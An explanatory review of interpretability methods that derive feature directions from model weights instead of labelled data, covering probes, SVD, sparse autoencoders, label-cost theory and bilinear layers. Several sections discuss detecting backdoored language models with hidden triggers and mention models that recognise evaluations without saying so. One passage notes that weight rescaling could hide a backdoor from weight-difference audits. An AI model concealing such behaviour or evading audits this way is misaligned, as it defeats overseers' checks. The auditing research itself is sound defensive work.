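# Finding interpretable features from model weights when labelled data is scarce

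## Probes, weights and what each method needs in data

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained neural network computes between its input and its output. In language models, much of this work involves looking for directions. A direction is a vector in the space of the model's internal states, or activations, that corresponds to some property of the text, such as whether a sentence is true. Researchers can use a direction to monitor the property while the model runs, or add the vector to the activations to see whether the output changes. They usually find directions by labelling examples that have the property and examples that lack it, then comparing the activations they produce. A smaller group of methods needs no labels and computes candidate directions from the network's weights, the numbers that are set during training and stay the same for every input. It is unclear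 how much labelling this can save, partly because "data-free" has become a loose term. A method may need no labels but still require a lot of text, or need no text but still require a second model.

### The residual stream and the directions in it

Current language models are nearly all transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector, the residual stream, as a communication channel between layers. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to it by multiplying its own result by another matrix and adding the product to the stream. The stream is therefore a running sum of the token's starting vector and whatever the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, one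 more fixed matrix, the unembedding, turns the sum into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which the model uses to predict the next token. The layers alternate between attention, whose parallel "heads" move information between positions, and feed-forward layers (also called MLPs), which work on each position separately.

Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. So there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to mean anything. The space is also crowded, because halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one. If the stream represents a property at all, it probably does so along a direction that combines several coordinates and overlaps with other directions.

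The assumption that properties lie along directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its appeal to word vectors in which "king" minus "queen" comes out close to "man" minus "woman". Such analogies held less consistently than this example suggests: one set of word vectors solved 75% of them on one test and under 30% on a larger one. The survey distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features linearly, from a weak version, that they represent some of them linearly. The strong version is false because transformers arrange the days of the week around a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, and Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity means little unless it specifies the model, the layer, the exact feature and the dataset. Some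 properties therefore have no single direction to find, however much labelled data is available.

### Directions from labelled examples

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote simple true and false statements from templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" and ran them through the LLaMA-2 models. For each statement, they recorded the residual stream at the final punctuation mark, at layer 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. This gives a vector x and a true or false label for each statement.

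A linear probe is a classifier fitted to such pairs. The usual choice is logistic regression, which fits a vector w and a number b so that σ(w·x + b) is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones, where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probe's direction is w. The difference of means requires no fitting. Its direction is θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, where μ⁺ is the average activation of the true statements and μ⁻ is the average activation of the false ones. To classify with it, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses equal numbers of positive and negative examples, scales θ to unit length, and puts the threshold midway between the two classes' average scores.

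The directions found by logistic regression and by the difference of means can be far apart. Suppose truth lies along one direction and an unrelated property, such as sentence topic, varies along another that isn't perpendicular to it. Logistic regression tilts w away from the topic direction because this cancels interference and reduces classification mistakes, but w then no longer points along truth. Topic averages out in the difference of means. Marks and Tegmark found that the difference of means was about as accurate as logistic regression and had more effect on the model's answers when they intervened with it.

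*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares the weight vectors of 150 probes on two models with a standard corrected version of each vector, which was almost identical to the difference of means. The median cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, was only 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The weight vector was also less stable than the difference of means. Between the two least similar of five versions trained on overlapping parts of the data, its median similarity was 0.82 in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen, against 0.99 for the difference of means. Agreement with "the probe" is therefore an ambiguous test of a weight-derived direction, because the direction could closely match the difference of means and still seem wrong when compared with the trained probe's weight vector.

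A difference-of-means direction can be built from very few labelled examples, but choosing its layer may take many more. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which concerns models that recognise a test without mentioning it, builds these directions from 16 pairs of contrasting prompts, from four pairs, and from a single pair. However, the study chose the layer for every probe using labelled reasoning traces from 100 prompts on each of eight benchmarks, so even the one-pair direction depended on a much larger labelled set. Very small sets can also give poor directions. In a few case studies on Claude 3 Sonnet, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) reports subtracting the activations on negative examples from those on positive ones, then looking at the texts that scored highest along the resulting direction. This produced no directions that the researchers could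 interpret.

### Why labels run short

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) studies backdoors, which are behaviours trained into a model that appear only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. An auditor who does not know the trigger cannot write a positive example to label, and often cannot look the trigger up in the training data either. By July 2025 people had posted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 7B on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and developers who release weights frequently do not release the full training data.

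In other cases examples exist but are too rare to collect, and then even methods that need no labels work less well. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. On one backdoored model, Zhong and Raghunathan found that PCA separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it when the mix contained 313 harmful prompts with the trigger, but failed when it contained ten. They also cite results from AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts, where PCA's F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, with 1 as perfect) fell from 0.695 to 0.038 when positive examples went from half of the data to 1%. This drop is weaker evidence than the ten-prompt failure, because it may not mean that PCA found worse directions. The same detector, catching 70% of positives and wrongly flagging 30% of negatives, would score 0.70 on balanced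 data and about 0.04 when 1% of examples are positive.

Finally, a label set can only test for concepts that someone has thought of. Lee and colleagues describe work by Nanda and others on a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or white stone were 62 to 75% accurate. Probes for whether the stone belonged to the player to move or to the opponent were 99% accurate. With only the black and white labels, a researcher could easily have concluded that the model had no linear representation of the board.

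### Directions from the weights

Interpretability researchers have long studied model weights. Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the matrices of tiny attention-only transformers to find which tokens raised the odds of which others. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) note in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* that work on activations has since become dominant.

The simplest weight-derived directions can be read directly from the weight matrices. Each row of the unembedding belongs to one vocabulary token and is a vector in the residual stream's space. Multiplying a middle layer's activations by the unembedding gives a readout called the logit lens, which *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) counts among the linear readouts that work surprisingly well. Feed-forward layers also supply candidates, because each neuron has its own output vector, which the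 layer adds to the stream in proportion to the neuron's activation. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) use these vectors unmodified as features in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*.

For a matrix as a whole the standard tool is the singular value decomposition (SVD). Take a layer that reads a vector x and writes y = Wx. However tangled W looks, its action always breaks down into separate channels. Each channel measures how much of one particular input direction x contains, multiplies that amount by a fixed strength, and writes the result along one particular output direction. In symbols,

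W = UΣVᵀ, so that Wx = σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·x)u₂ + …

The columns of V are the right singular vectors v₁, v₂ and so on, which are the directions the layer reads. The columns of U are the left singular vectors, the directions it writes. The diagonal of Σ holds the singular values, which give the strengths of these directions, largest first. Zhong and Raghunathan use this convention. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) write their vectors as rows and put the matrix on the right, so their left singular vectors are the directions read and their right singular vectors are the directions written. They apply the SVD to attention heads in CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared space. The strongest output direction of one head lies close to phrases such as "pink red" and "red telephone".

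The algebra does not guarantee such a tidy result. The singular vectors in each set are orthogonal by construction, but the model's features need not be. Two channels of nearly equal strength can blend into each other. The sign is also arbitrary, since flipping both vectors of a pair leaves W unchanged, so outside information is needed to distinguish "more red" from "less red". A large singular value means only that the layer would strongly amplify a direction if the inputs contained it.

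### Learned dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also avoid labels, but they have to be trained on activations. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a long list, called its dictionary. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) defines an SAE in two steps. The encoder f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) turns an activation into a long list of coefficients, where σ is now a function that sets most of them to zero. The decoder x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec then rebuilds the activation from the columns of W_dec, which are the directions in the dictionary. Training penalises both rebuilding error and the number of nonzero coefficients.

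A transcoder has the same form, but it predicts a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced this use of transcoders so that researchers could trace connections through feed-forward layers independently of the particular input.

SAEs and transcoders both need a lot of text. Google DeepMind's first public collection, *Gemma Scope* (2024), used 4 to 16 billion tokens for each of more than 400 SAEs, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports a similar scale for transcoders, up to billions of tokens. *Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that this training "amortizes" because one run yields directions for many concepts, while a probe needs a new dataset for each. This advantage does not apply to concepts missing from the training text. For example, Zhong and Raghunathan point out that an SAE trained on hardly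 any activations from triggered inputs will have no feature for a backdoor's trigger.

### A scale of data needs

Methods can be ranked by the data they use to find a direction for a given property. Data-free methods use the least, since they run no inputs through the model. Some methods use unlabelled text, and others add a handful of labels, but only to choose among existing candidate directions. Conventional probes use the most, a full labelled set. A difference of means built from one or four pairs uses as few labels as the methods that choose among candidates, but uses them to construct the direction, which makes it the natural alternative to those methods.

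The ranking leaves out requirements other than data. Zhong and Raghunathan work on the weight difference, a fine-tuned model's weights minus those of the model it came from, so they need both models. Pearce and colleagues' method requires bilinear layers, a variant of the feed-forward layer that is simple enough to analyse from its weights alone. The Jacobian lens from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives each vocabulary token a direction by averaging the network's derivatives. It is one step higher in the ranking but needs surprisingly little text.

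| Source | Origin of the directions | Data to compute them | Other needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentile and colleagues | SVD of attention heads in CLIP | None | A list of concepts and CLIP's text encoder, for naming |
| Zhong and Raghunathan | SVD of a weight difference | None | The base model; about 50,000 ordinary chats, for calibration |
| Pearce and colleagues | Decomposition of bilinear layers | None | A special architecture; SAE dictionaries for the language-model results |
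| Ye and colleagues | Feed-forward output vectors | None | Text that shows when each neuron is active |
| *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* | Jacobian lens | 1,000 unlabelled prompts | Derivatives through the later layers |
| *Gemma Scope* | SAE dictionaries | 4 to 16 billion tokens per SAE | A large training run |

Gentile and colleagues and Zhong and Raghunathan both call their methods data-free, which is accurate for computing directions. Using or naming those directions does take data. CLIP's text encoder can put words to a direction because its developers trained it on a vast number of captioned images, so others had already done the labelling. *Watch the Weights* uses 50,000 chats to establish how strongly normal text activates each direction. For open-ended auditing, Zhong and Raghunathan look at the chats that score highest and lowest, and they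 acknowledge that this can only find behaviours that occur somewhere in those chats. The base model is also hard to do without. When they took the SVD of the fine-tuned weights alone, detection was perfect on some models and nearly random on others.

### A strong claim and a modest one

The strong claim for weight-based methods is that weights can replace labels. A researcher would compute a direction for a property from the model's parameters, recognise it without any labelled examples, and find that it works about as well as a probe. The more modest claim is that weights supply a short list of candidate directions and a few labels pick the right one. For example, Zhong and Raghunathan keep the top 20 singular vectors from each of two matrices per layer, which gives 1,280 candidates in a 32-layer model, whereas a probe has to fit thousands of continuous coordinates.

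The modest claim fails if the property's direction is not on the list, and more labels will not fix that. The strong claim also requires someone to identify the right entry, because singular vectors don't come with descriptions of what they represent. Checking either claim takes labelled examples. Zhong and Raghunathan could report detection rates because they knew the triggers in the backdoored models they tested. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model would not know the triggers.

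## The theoretical argument: how many labels a direction costs

How many labels a weight-derived direction could save depends on how many the conventional methods need. The simplest of these methods is the difference of means, and in an idealised setting a short calculation gives the number of labels it needs. Suppose that the activations of each class scatter around their true average with standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions, and that the two true averages are a distance Δ apart. A researcher labels n examples, half from each class, and subtracts one sample average from the other.

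### Fitting a direction

Each sample average rests on n/2 examples, so it misses the true average by a random error with variance 2σ²/n in every dimension. Subtracting the averages combines their errors, which raises the variance to 4σ²/n. Over d dimensions the squared length of the error comes to about 4dσ²/n, and when d is large nearly all of the error is at right angles to the true difference. The estimate is then the long side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are Δ and the error. Its cosine similarity with the true direction is

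c ≈ Δ / √(Δ² + 4dσ²/n).

Projecting activations onto a direction with cosine c shrinks the gap between the classes from Δ to cΔ but leaves the noise at σ. A threshold at the midpoint is cΔ/2 away from each class's average, so

accuracy = Φ(cΔ/2σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Watanabe, Hyodo and colleagues (2014), in *Asymptotic Properties of the Misclassification Errors for Euclidean Distance Discriminant Rule*, derived the error rate of this classifier for data with more dimensions than examples. With equal noise in every dimension and an even split of labels, their result reduces to these two formulas.

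Take d = 4,096, the width of Llama-3-8B's hidden states, with σ = 1 and Δ = 4. Even the true direction would classify only 97.7% of examples correctly, because the classes overlap. With 16 labels the difference of means has a cosine of 0.12 and an accuracy of about 60%. With 1,024 labels the cosine is 0.71 and the accuracy is 92%. A weight-derived direction with a cosine of 0.5 would reach 84% without any labels (apart from its sign and threshold), and the difference of means needs about 341 labels to match it. In general the break-even point is

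n = (4dσ²/Δ²) · c²/(1 − c²).

| Cosine of the weight-derived direction | Its accuracy | Labels to match it, d = 4,096 | Labels to match it, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 73% | 101 | 2 to 3 |
| 0.5 | 84% | 341 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 92% | 984 | 24 |
| 0.9 | 96% | 4,365 | 107 |

The cosine of 0.5 is a demanding assumption. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any given direction, and the best of 1,280 random vectors would reach only about 0.05. Reaching 0.5 would therefore require the weights to contain information about the property.

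The last column of the table assumes that all the variation, including the true difference and the weight-derived direction, lies in 100 dimensions. Break-even at a cosine of 0.5 then falls from 341 labels to about 8, and 16 labels give 89% accuracy instead of 60%. The formula is less accurate with so few dimensions and labels, but the drop is far larger than any such error. The case for weights therefore depends on the effective dimension of the activations, which can be much smaller than the number of coordinates. *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the activations for one task often lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it.

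A common measure of effective dimension is the participation ratio, which *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) defines from the variances λᵢ of the activations along their principal axes:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

It equals d when every axis has the same variance and 1 when a single axis has all of it. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports values from 33 to 65 for the bulk of the residual stream, which excludes the few directions most closely tied to the model's next prediction. The values did not grow with the model's width. Two models with 8,192 dimensions had values of 36.0 and 42.5, while the narrowest models, with 2,880 dimensions, were at the top of the range. If these figures carried over to the noise within a class, real models would be closer to the 100-dimension column than to the 4,096-dimension one, and a handful of labels could be enough.

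A low participation ratio does not guarantee that, though. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion, that learning from few examples works better when a class varies along many dimensions. Going from 4,096 dimensions to 100 at σ = 1 kept the noise along each direction constant, which removed almost 98% of the total. Li and colleagues instead compare classes with the same total noise, so spreading it over more dimensions leaves less along any one direction. If all the original noise were concentrated in 100 dimensions, σ would rise to 6.4 and break-even would still be 341 labels. Both directions would also be much worse, with even the true one only 62% accurate. To predict the label cost, a researcher has to measure the total noise within each class relative to Δ², as well as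 the participation ratio.

Li and colleagues tested their theory on ResNet50, a pretrained image network. They averaged one, two or five examples of each of two new object categories and assigned new images to the nearer average. The theory predicted the error rates well, and accuracy was good even with so few examples. More elaborate classifiers did no better. *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* applies the same theory to LLaMa-3-8B. These results suggest that the 4,096-dimension calculation overestimates the number of labels needed for ordinary concepts, although only measured learning curves can show how many a particular property needs.

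An estimator that needs fewer labels has to make a more restrictive assumption. *High dimensional gaussian classification* (2008) points out that without prior assumptions the sample mean is the best estimate of the true mean by squared error. (Shrinking the estimate towards zero can reduce the squared error, but it leaves the direction unchanged.) One possible assumption is that the noise lies mostly along a few axes, which a researcher can find from unlabelled text. Marks and Tegmark use a version of this idea when the test data resemble the training data, multiplying the difference of means by the inverse of the noise covariance to give less weight to noisy directions. Another assumption is that the true direction lies close to one of a fixed list of vectors, which a weight-based method provides.

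### Choosing from a list

Suppose that exactly one of the 1,280 candidates from Zhong and Raghunathan's method separates the classes perfectly, and that the rest do no better than flipping a coin. Assume also that each candidate comes with a threshold, which unlabelled activations could supply. A useless candidate classifies n labelled examples correctly by luck with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the probability that at least one of the 1,279 does so is at most

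1,279 × 2⁻ⁿ.

This falls below 5% at n = 15. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so each candidate counts twice, which adds one label. The dimension d does not appear in the calculation. Doubling the list adds one label, and a list of a million candidates would need 25.

Perfect candidates are unlikely, and imperfect ones cost much more. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, prove that

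2 ln(2H/δ) / ε²

labels are enough to choose from H candidates and, with probability 1 − δ, end up within ε of the best one's error rate. The cost still grows only with the logarithm of the list, but it now also grows with 1/ε². For 1,280 candidates and 95% confidence, the bound is 2,169 labels to get within ten percentage points of the best candidate and 8,675 to get within five.

These guarantees cover the worst case, and a specific case can need far fewer labels. Suppose the best candidate is 84% accurate, the others are at chance, and their mistakes are independent. A standard tail bound (the Chernoff bound) shows that 71 labels are enough for the best candidate to come first with 95% probability. Under the earlier assumptions, a difference of means fitted to the same 71 labels would be about 69% accurate in 4,096 dimensions and 96% accurate in 100. Choosing from the list is therefore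 more accurate than fitting in 4,096 dimensions but clearly less accurate in 100. Choosing also takes more labels when another candidate is close in accuracy. By the same bound, ruling out a single competitor with 74% accuracy can take up to 196 labels.

Correlated candidates are harder to tell apart. Singular vectors from neighbouring layers may point in almost the same direction, and then only the examples on which they disagree help to choose between them. If they disagree on 2% of examples, a researcher needs about 50 labels to get one that helps. When both candidates track the right property, choosing the wrong one makes almost no difference. Correlation also leaves fewer distinct options in the list than its length suggests.

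A candidate that tracks the wrong property is a bigger problem when that property occurs with the right one in the labelled examples. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), which uses labels to pick out individual neurons, gives the example of a dataset of people's names, some of them politicians. A neuron for politicians and a neuron for all political content would both separate the politicians from the other people. More labelled names would not help distinguish the two neurons, since the dataset needs political text that does not name a politician. For a backdoor, the labelled set would have to include harmful prompts both with and without the trigger, which is impossible without knowing the trigger.

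Learning structure first and naming it afterwards is an older idea than language models. *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples When the Model Is Imperfect* reviews theory for data that come from a mixture of separate groups, one for each class. Unlabelled examples can reveal the groups, and a few labels then show which class each group represents. The paper reports that labelled examples can become exponentially more valuable than unlabelled ones in this setting, but describes the assumption as doubtful for real data. Where the assumption holds, unlabelled activations could provide the direction just as well as weights could, unless one group is very rare.

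### Present in the activations, or used by the model

Weights might also provide a different kind of information from probes. A successful probe shows that a property is present in the activations, but later layers may not use it. A weight matrix shows which directions a layer can read and which it can write. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from Apollo Research, distinguishes "features of the activations", which describe statistical patterns in the activations, from "features of the model", which the model's own computations use. It argues that methods which break up one layer's activations in isolation will tend to find features of the activations.

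In one of its examples, a small network approximates x² from a single number x. Each of its ten hidden neurons applies a simple bent-line function to x, and the output is a weighted sum of the results. The hidden layer has ten dimensions, but the output depends on only one direction among them, which can be read directly from the output weights. Someone studying only the hidden activations would have no reason to single out that direction, and PCA or an SAE would probably return others.

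The example is a weaker objection to labelled probes than to unsupervised methods. A researcher who guessed that the network computes x² could fit a probe to that target and find a suitable direction. But linear probes on the same ten neurons can also recover, fairly well, other functions of x that the network never uses. The researcher therefore couldn't tell from a probe's accuracy whether the network uses the function it recovers.

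An SAE can also divide up features differently from the model. Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. Because SAE training favours few active features, the SAE will probably learn one feature for each of the four combinations instead of one for each colour and each shape. The weights of the later layers contain the information needed to tell which division the model uses.

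Measurements on real models suggest that much of what is in the early activations has little effect on the output. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) measured how small changes to the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B carry through to the last layer. It used effective rank, which counts directions according to how strongly the network passes them on, and found a value of about seven out of a possible 4,096. Training creates most of this bottleneck. In another model, OLMo, the effective rank fell from about 326 before training to about 42 late in training. However, the seven directions may differ between inputs, and a direction that the network passes on weakly can still affect the output.

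In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) split the weight matrices of a 12-block transformer into simple parts, each of which reads along one direction and writes along another. They then exchanged the output directions of two pairs of parts involved in completing "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". The edited model swapped the two completions, and its predictions on most other text hardly changed. This is good evidence that these parts produce the completions, although short memorised sequences are an easy case.

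The method still uses data, both the prompts of interest and a stream of general text. Leaving out the general text makes the results worse. The prompts cover only part of the activation space, and the components' directions are arbitrary outside that part. When Vigouroux and Sharkey removed components found without the general text, the model's behaviour on unrelated text got worse.

One reader objected to the argument against activations, saying that a person could know everything about the weights of a classifier that separates A from B and still not know whether it is safe, without knowing what A and B are. The same weights could be harmless on one kind of input and dangerous on another. In the discussion of *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, one of its authors agreed that the case against activations was "not a knockdown argument". Weights also show what a layer can read,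 which is not the same as what it does read. Some connections in the weights may only be interference between features that share dimensions, and others may respond to inputs that never occur.

### The SVD ignores which inputs occur

The main theoretical objection to using the SVD follows from this last point. Ranking directions by singular value amounts to assuming that inputs are equally spread in all directions. Consider a layer with two inputs, two outputs and the matrix

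W = diag(3, 1),

which multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second unchanged. The SVD puts the first direction on top, with a singular value of 3 against 1. Now suppose that the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.1 across real inputs and the second has a standard deviation of 2. The outputs then have standard deviations of 0.3 and 2, so the second direction accounts for almost 98% of the variance in the layer's output, even though the SVD ranks it last.

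Researchers who compress language models have run into the same problem, because they want to keep only the parts of a matrix that matter. Koike-Akino, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LatentLLM*, compare two ways of measuring the error when a simpler matrix Ŵ replaces W. Cutting off the plain SVD minimises ‖W − Ŵ‖², the difference between the matrices themselves. The error that affects the model is the average difference in output on real inputs:

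E‖Wx − Ŵx‖² = tr[(W − Ŵ)C(W − Ŵ)ᵀ] = ‖WC^½ − ŴC^½‖²,

where C = E[xxᵀ] is the covariance of the inputs (taken around zero instead of around their mean) and C^½ is its matrix square root. The right-hand side has the same form as the plain error with WC^½ in place of W, so the best approximation comes from the SVD of WC^½. In the example,

WC^½ = diag(3, 1) · diag(0.1, 2) = diag(0.3, 2),

and the second direction now comes first. *Zero Sum SVD* (2026) proves that any matrix S with SSᵀ = C works as well as the square root.

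The remedy needs data but no labels. *CARE* (2026), another compression method, estimates the covariance from small batches of text. In 4,096 dimensions, the estimate needs at least 4,096 token positions to cover every direction, which is a few pages of text, and more to be stable. Covariance weighting treats all changes in a layer's output as equally important, so *LSVD* (2026) also weights the outputs by how much they affect the model's loss.

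Covariance weighting has a drawback that matters more for interpretability than for compression. The left singular vectors of WC^½ are the eigenvectors of WCWᵀ, which is the covariance of the layer's outputs. Apart from centring, they are therefore the same directions that PCA would find in the layer's outputs on the same text. Using them is in effect a return to studying activations, which can miss rare properties. Suppose the first coordinate in the example responds to a backdoor trigger that ordinary text almost never contains. The plain SVD ranks this coordinate first, but covariance weighting moves it to the bottom. The plain ranking could therefore be better for finding hidden behaviour, and the weighted one for describing what a layer usually does.

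An intermediate option, used by Koike-Akino and colleagues, is to add a small constant λ to the variance in every direction so that the estimate stays usable when data are limited. As λ grows, the result approaches the plain SVD. In the example, the ranking switches when λ reaches about 0.49. The right value for interpretability depends on whether the researcher is looking for common or rare properties, so the calculation alone cannot determine it.

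### The choice of coordinates

Singular vectors can also change when the network's function does not. If a matrix A passes its result directly to a matrix B, together they compute BAx. For any invertible matrix M, replacing A with MA and B with BM⁻¹ leaves the result the same. For example, if A = diag(3, 1), B is the identity and M = diag(1/3, 3), the new first matrix is diag(1, 3), so its strongest direction is now the second one. If M is a rotation, it turns the singular vectors that lie in the space between A and B, but the singular values and the singular vectors on the other side of each matrix stay the same.

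Real transformers contain such pairs. In an attention head, the value matrix reads from the residual stream and the output matrix writes back to it, with no nonlinear step between them to fix the head's internal coordinates. Gentile and colleagues avoid the problem by taking the SVD of the product of the two matrices, which does not depend on those coordinates. Zhong and Raghunathan take the SVD of changes to the output matrix alone, so the directions they find can depend on the scaling of those coordinates.

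Feed-forward layers are more constrained because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Gurnee and colleagues explain that this rules out arbitrary rotations and makes individual neurons more likely to be meaningful. Rescaling is still possible in many designs. If a neuron uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, doubling its input weights and halving its output weights leaves the layer's output the same but can change the singular vectors of both matrices. In principle, someone releasing a backdoored model could use this rescaling to make large weight changes that have no effect, hiding the backdoor from a comparison with the base model.

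With covariance weighting, the ranking of output directions depends on the layer's outputs on the chosen text, not on how the network scales its internal coordinates. If those coordinates change by M, the weight matrix W applied to them becomes WM⁻¹ and their covariance C becomes MCMᵀ, so the covariance of the outputs is still WCWᵀ. Multiplying neighbouring matrices together has a similar effect and needs no text, but it works only where no nonlinear step separates them.

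## Tests on networks where the right answer is known

When researchers already know what a network computes, they can compare a direction derived from its weights with the correct one. They may know because they built the task around a simple rule, or because someone has worked out the network's whole algorithm. The comparison can show whether a method recovers the known answer or returns something plausible but wrong. Success doesn't show that ordinary models are as easy to interpret, because the test networks are small and researchers often choose the task or the architecture to suit the method.

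### The bilinear layer

Ordinary feed-forward layers are hard to analyse from their weights because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its input. A bilinear layer uses multiplication instead. It has two weight matrices, W and V, and computes

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Let w be one neuron's row of W and v its row of V. The neuron's value is then the product of two weighted sums of the inputs:

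(w·x)(v·x) = xᵀ(wvᵀ)x.

The matrix wvᵀ is the neuron's interaction matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is the weight on the product xᵢxⱼ. Since xᵢxⱼ and xⱼxᵢ are the same number, only the sum of entries (i, j) and (j, i) affects the output. Replacing both entries with their average gives the symmetric matrix ½(wvᵀ + vwᵀ) and leaves the output unchanged.

Take w = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1). The neuron computes

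(x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂².

Both rows of its interaction matrix are (1, −1). Replacing the two off-diagonal entries, −1 and 1, with their average, zero, gives diag(1, −1). An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix only stretches or flips, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. Here the eigenvectors are the two coordinate axes, with eigenvalues 1 and −1. Neither axis is visible in w or v alone, since both vectors point diagonally.

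A full layer has many neurons, and a further matrix combines them into outputs. To study one output direction, such as the score for the digit 5, Pearce and colleagues add up the neurons' interaction matrices, weighting each by how much its neuron contributes to that direction. A symmetric matrix always has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, v₂ and so on (the subscripts distinguish them from the weight row v), with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on. The output along the chosen direction is exactly

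λ₁(v₁ᵀx)² + λ₂(v₂ᵀx)² + …,

the sum of λᵢ(vᵢᵀx)² over all the eigenvectors. The calculation uses no inputs.

Unlike singular vectors, the eigenvectors do not depend on how the layer scales its neurons, because doubling a neuron's w and halving its v leaves the interaction matrix unchanged. But their ranking, like the SVD's, does not depend on which inputs occur. Because of the squares, the layer responds equally to a pattern and its negative.

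### Digits, clothing and a hidden rule

Pearce and colleagues trained small classifiers, each with one bilinear layer, on images of handwritten digits and of clothing. They used the class scores as output directions, so each set of eigenvectors corresponded to a known class. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors responded to the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two to the bottom of the digit. For clothing, the top eigenvectors responded to edges such as the gap between trouser legs.

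The top eigenvectors were similar across training runs, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The match was weaker between networks of very different sizes. In an earlier version of the work, *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), the top eigenvectors of a 30-dimensional network and a 300-dimensional one had similarities of 0.5 to 0.6.

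The clean pictures depended partly on how the researchers trained the networks. When they didn't add random noise to the training images, the eigenvectors had large weights on stray pixels near the edge, which is a sign of overfitting. Pearce and colleagues exploited this by using the eigenvectors to build masks, which are patterns added to an image to make the network misread it. They built the masks without running any images through the network. A mask for the digit 3 lowered accuracy much more than the same pixels in shuffled order, and the network misread many of the altered images as 3s. For a network trained without noise, a mask worked even when it covered only edge pixels that were active in fewer than 1% of images. The masks are stronger evidence than the pictures because they show that the eigenvectors affect the network's answers.

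In 2023, Stephen Casper trained a classifier on digit images labelled by a hidden rule and challenged others to work out the rule from the network. This question has a more definite answer than how a network should recognise a 5, which isn't settled by knowing what a 5 looks like. An image counted as "true" if it closely resembled one particular picture of a 1, or the same picture with light and dark reversed. The first researchers to solve the challenge combined several methods and needed the original dataset and a hint.

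Pearce and colleagues' method does not work on the original network, so they trained a bilinear one on the same task. They decomposed the difference between its "true" and "false" scores and found one large positive eigenvalue. The matching eigenvector looked like the target picture and was enough to perform the task. Two weaker eigenvectors seemed to fit quirks of the training images and disappeared with stronger regularisation.

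The method clearly recovered a rule from weights without labelled examples, but the task suited it unusually well. A rule that accepts a picture or its reverse is close to what a single squared term computes, so one eigenvector was enough. The answer was also easy to recognise because the eigenvector could be displayed as an image, which isn't possible for a direction in the middle of a language model.

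### Bilinear language models

For language models, Pearce and colleagues relied on SAEs to find meaningful input and output directions. They trained a six-layer bilinear transformer on simple children's stories, then trained SAEs on its activations. They could use the weights to see how a layer builds one SAE feature from others, but the SAEs had learned those features from about 150 million tokens of data.

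The main example from Pearce and colleagues is a feature that responds to words such as "not" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely to follow. Its interaction matrix has two eigenvalues that stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. This is nearly the structure of the two-input example, x₁² − x₂², so the same arithmetic applies. If negative sentiment adds (1, 1) to the input and negation adds (1, −1), either one alone gives 1 − 1 = 0, but together they give (2, 0) and an output of 4. The layer therefore responds to the combination of "not" and negative sentiment, and hardly at all to either by itself. Using only the eigenvectors for these two eigenvalues, Pearce and colleagues predicted the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66.

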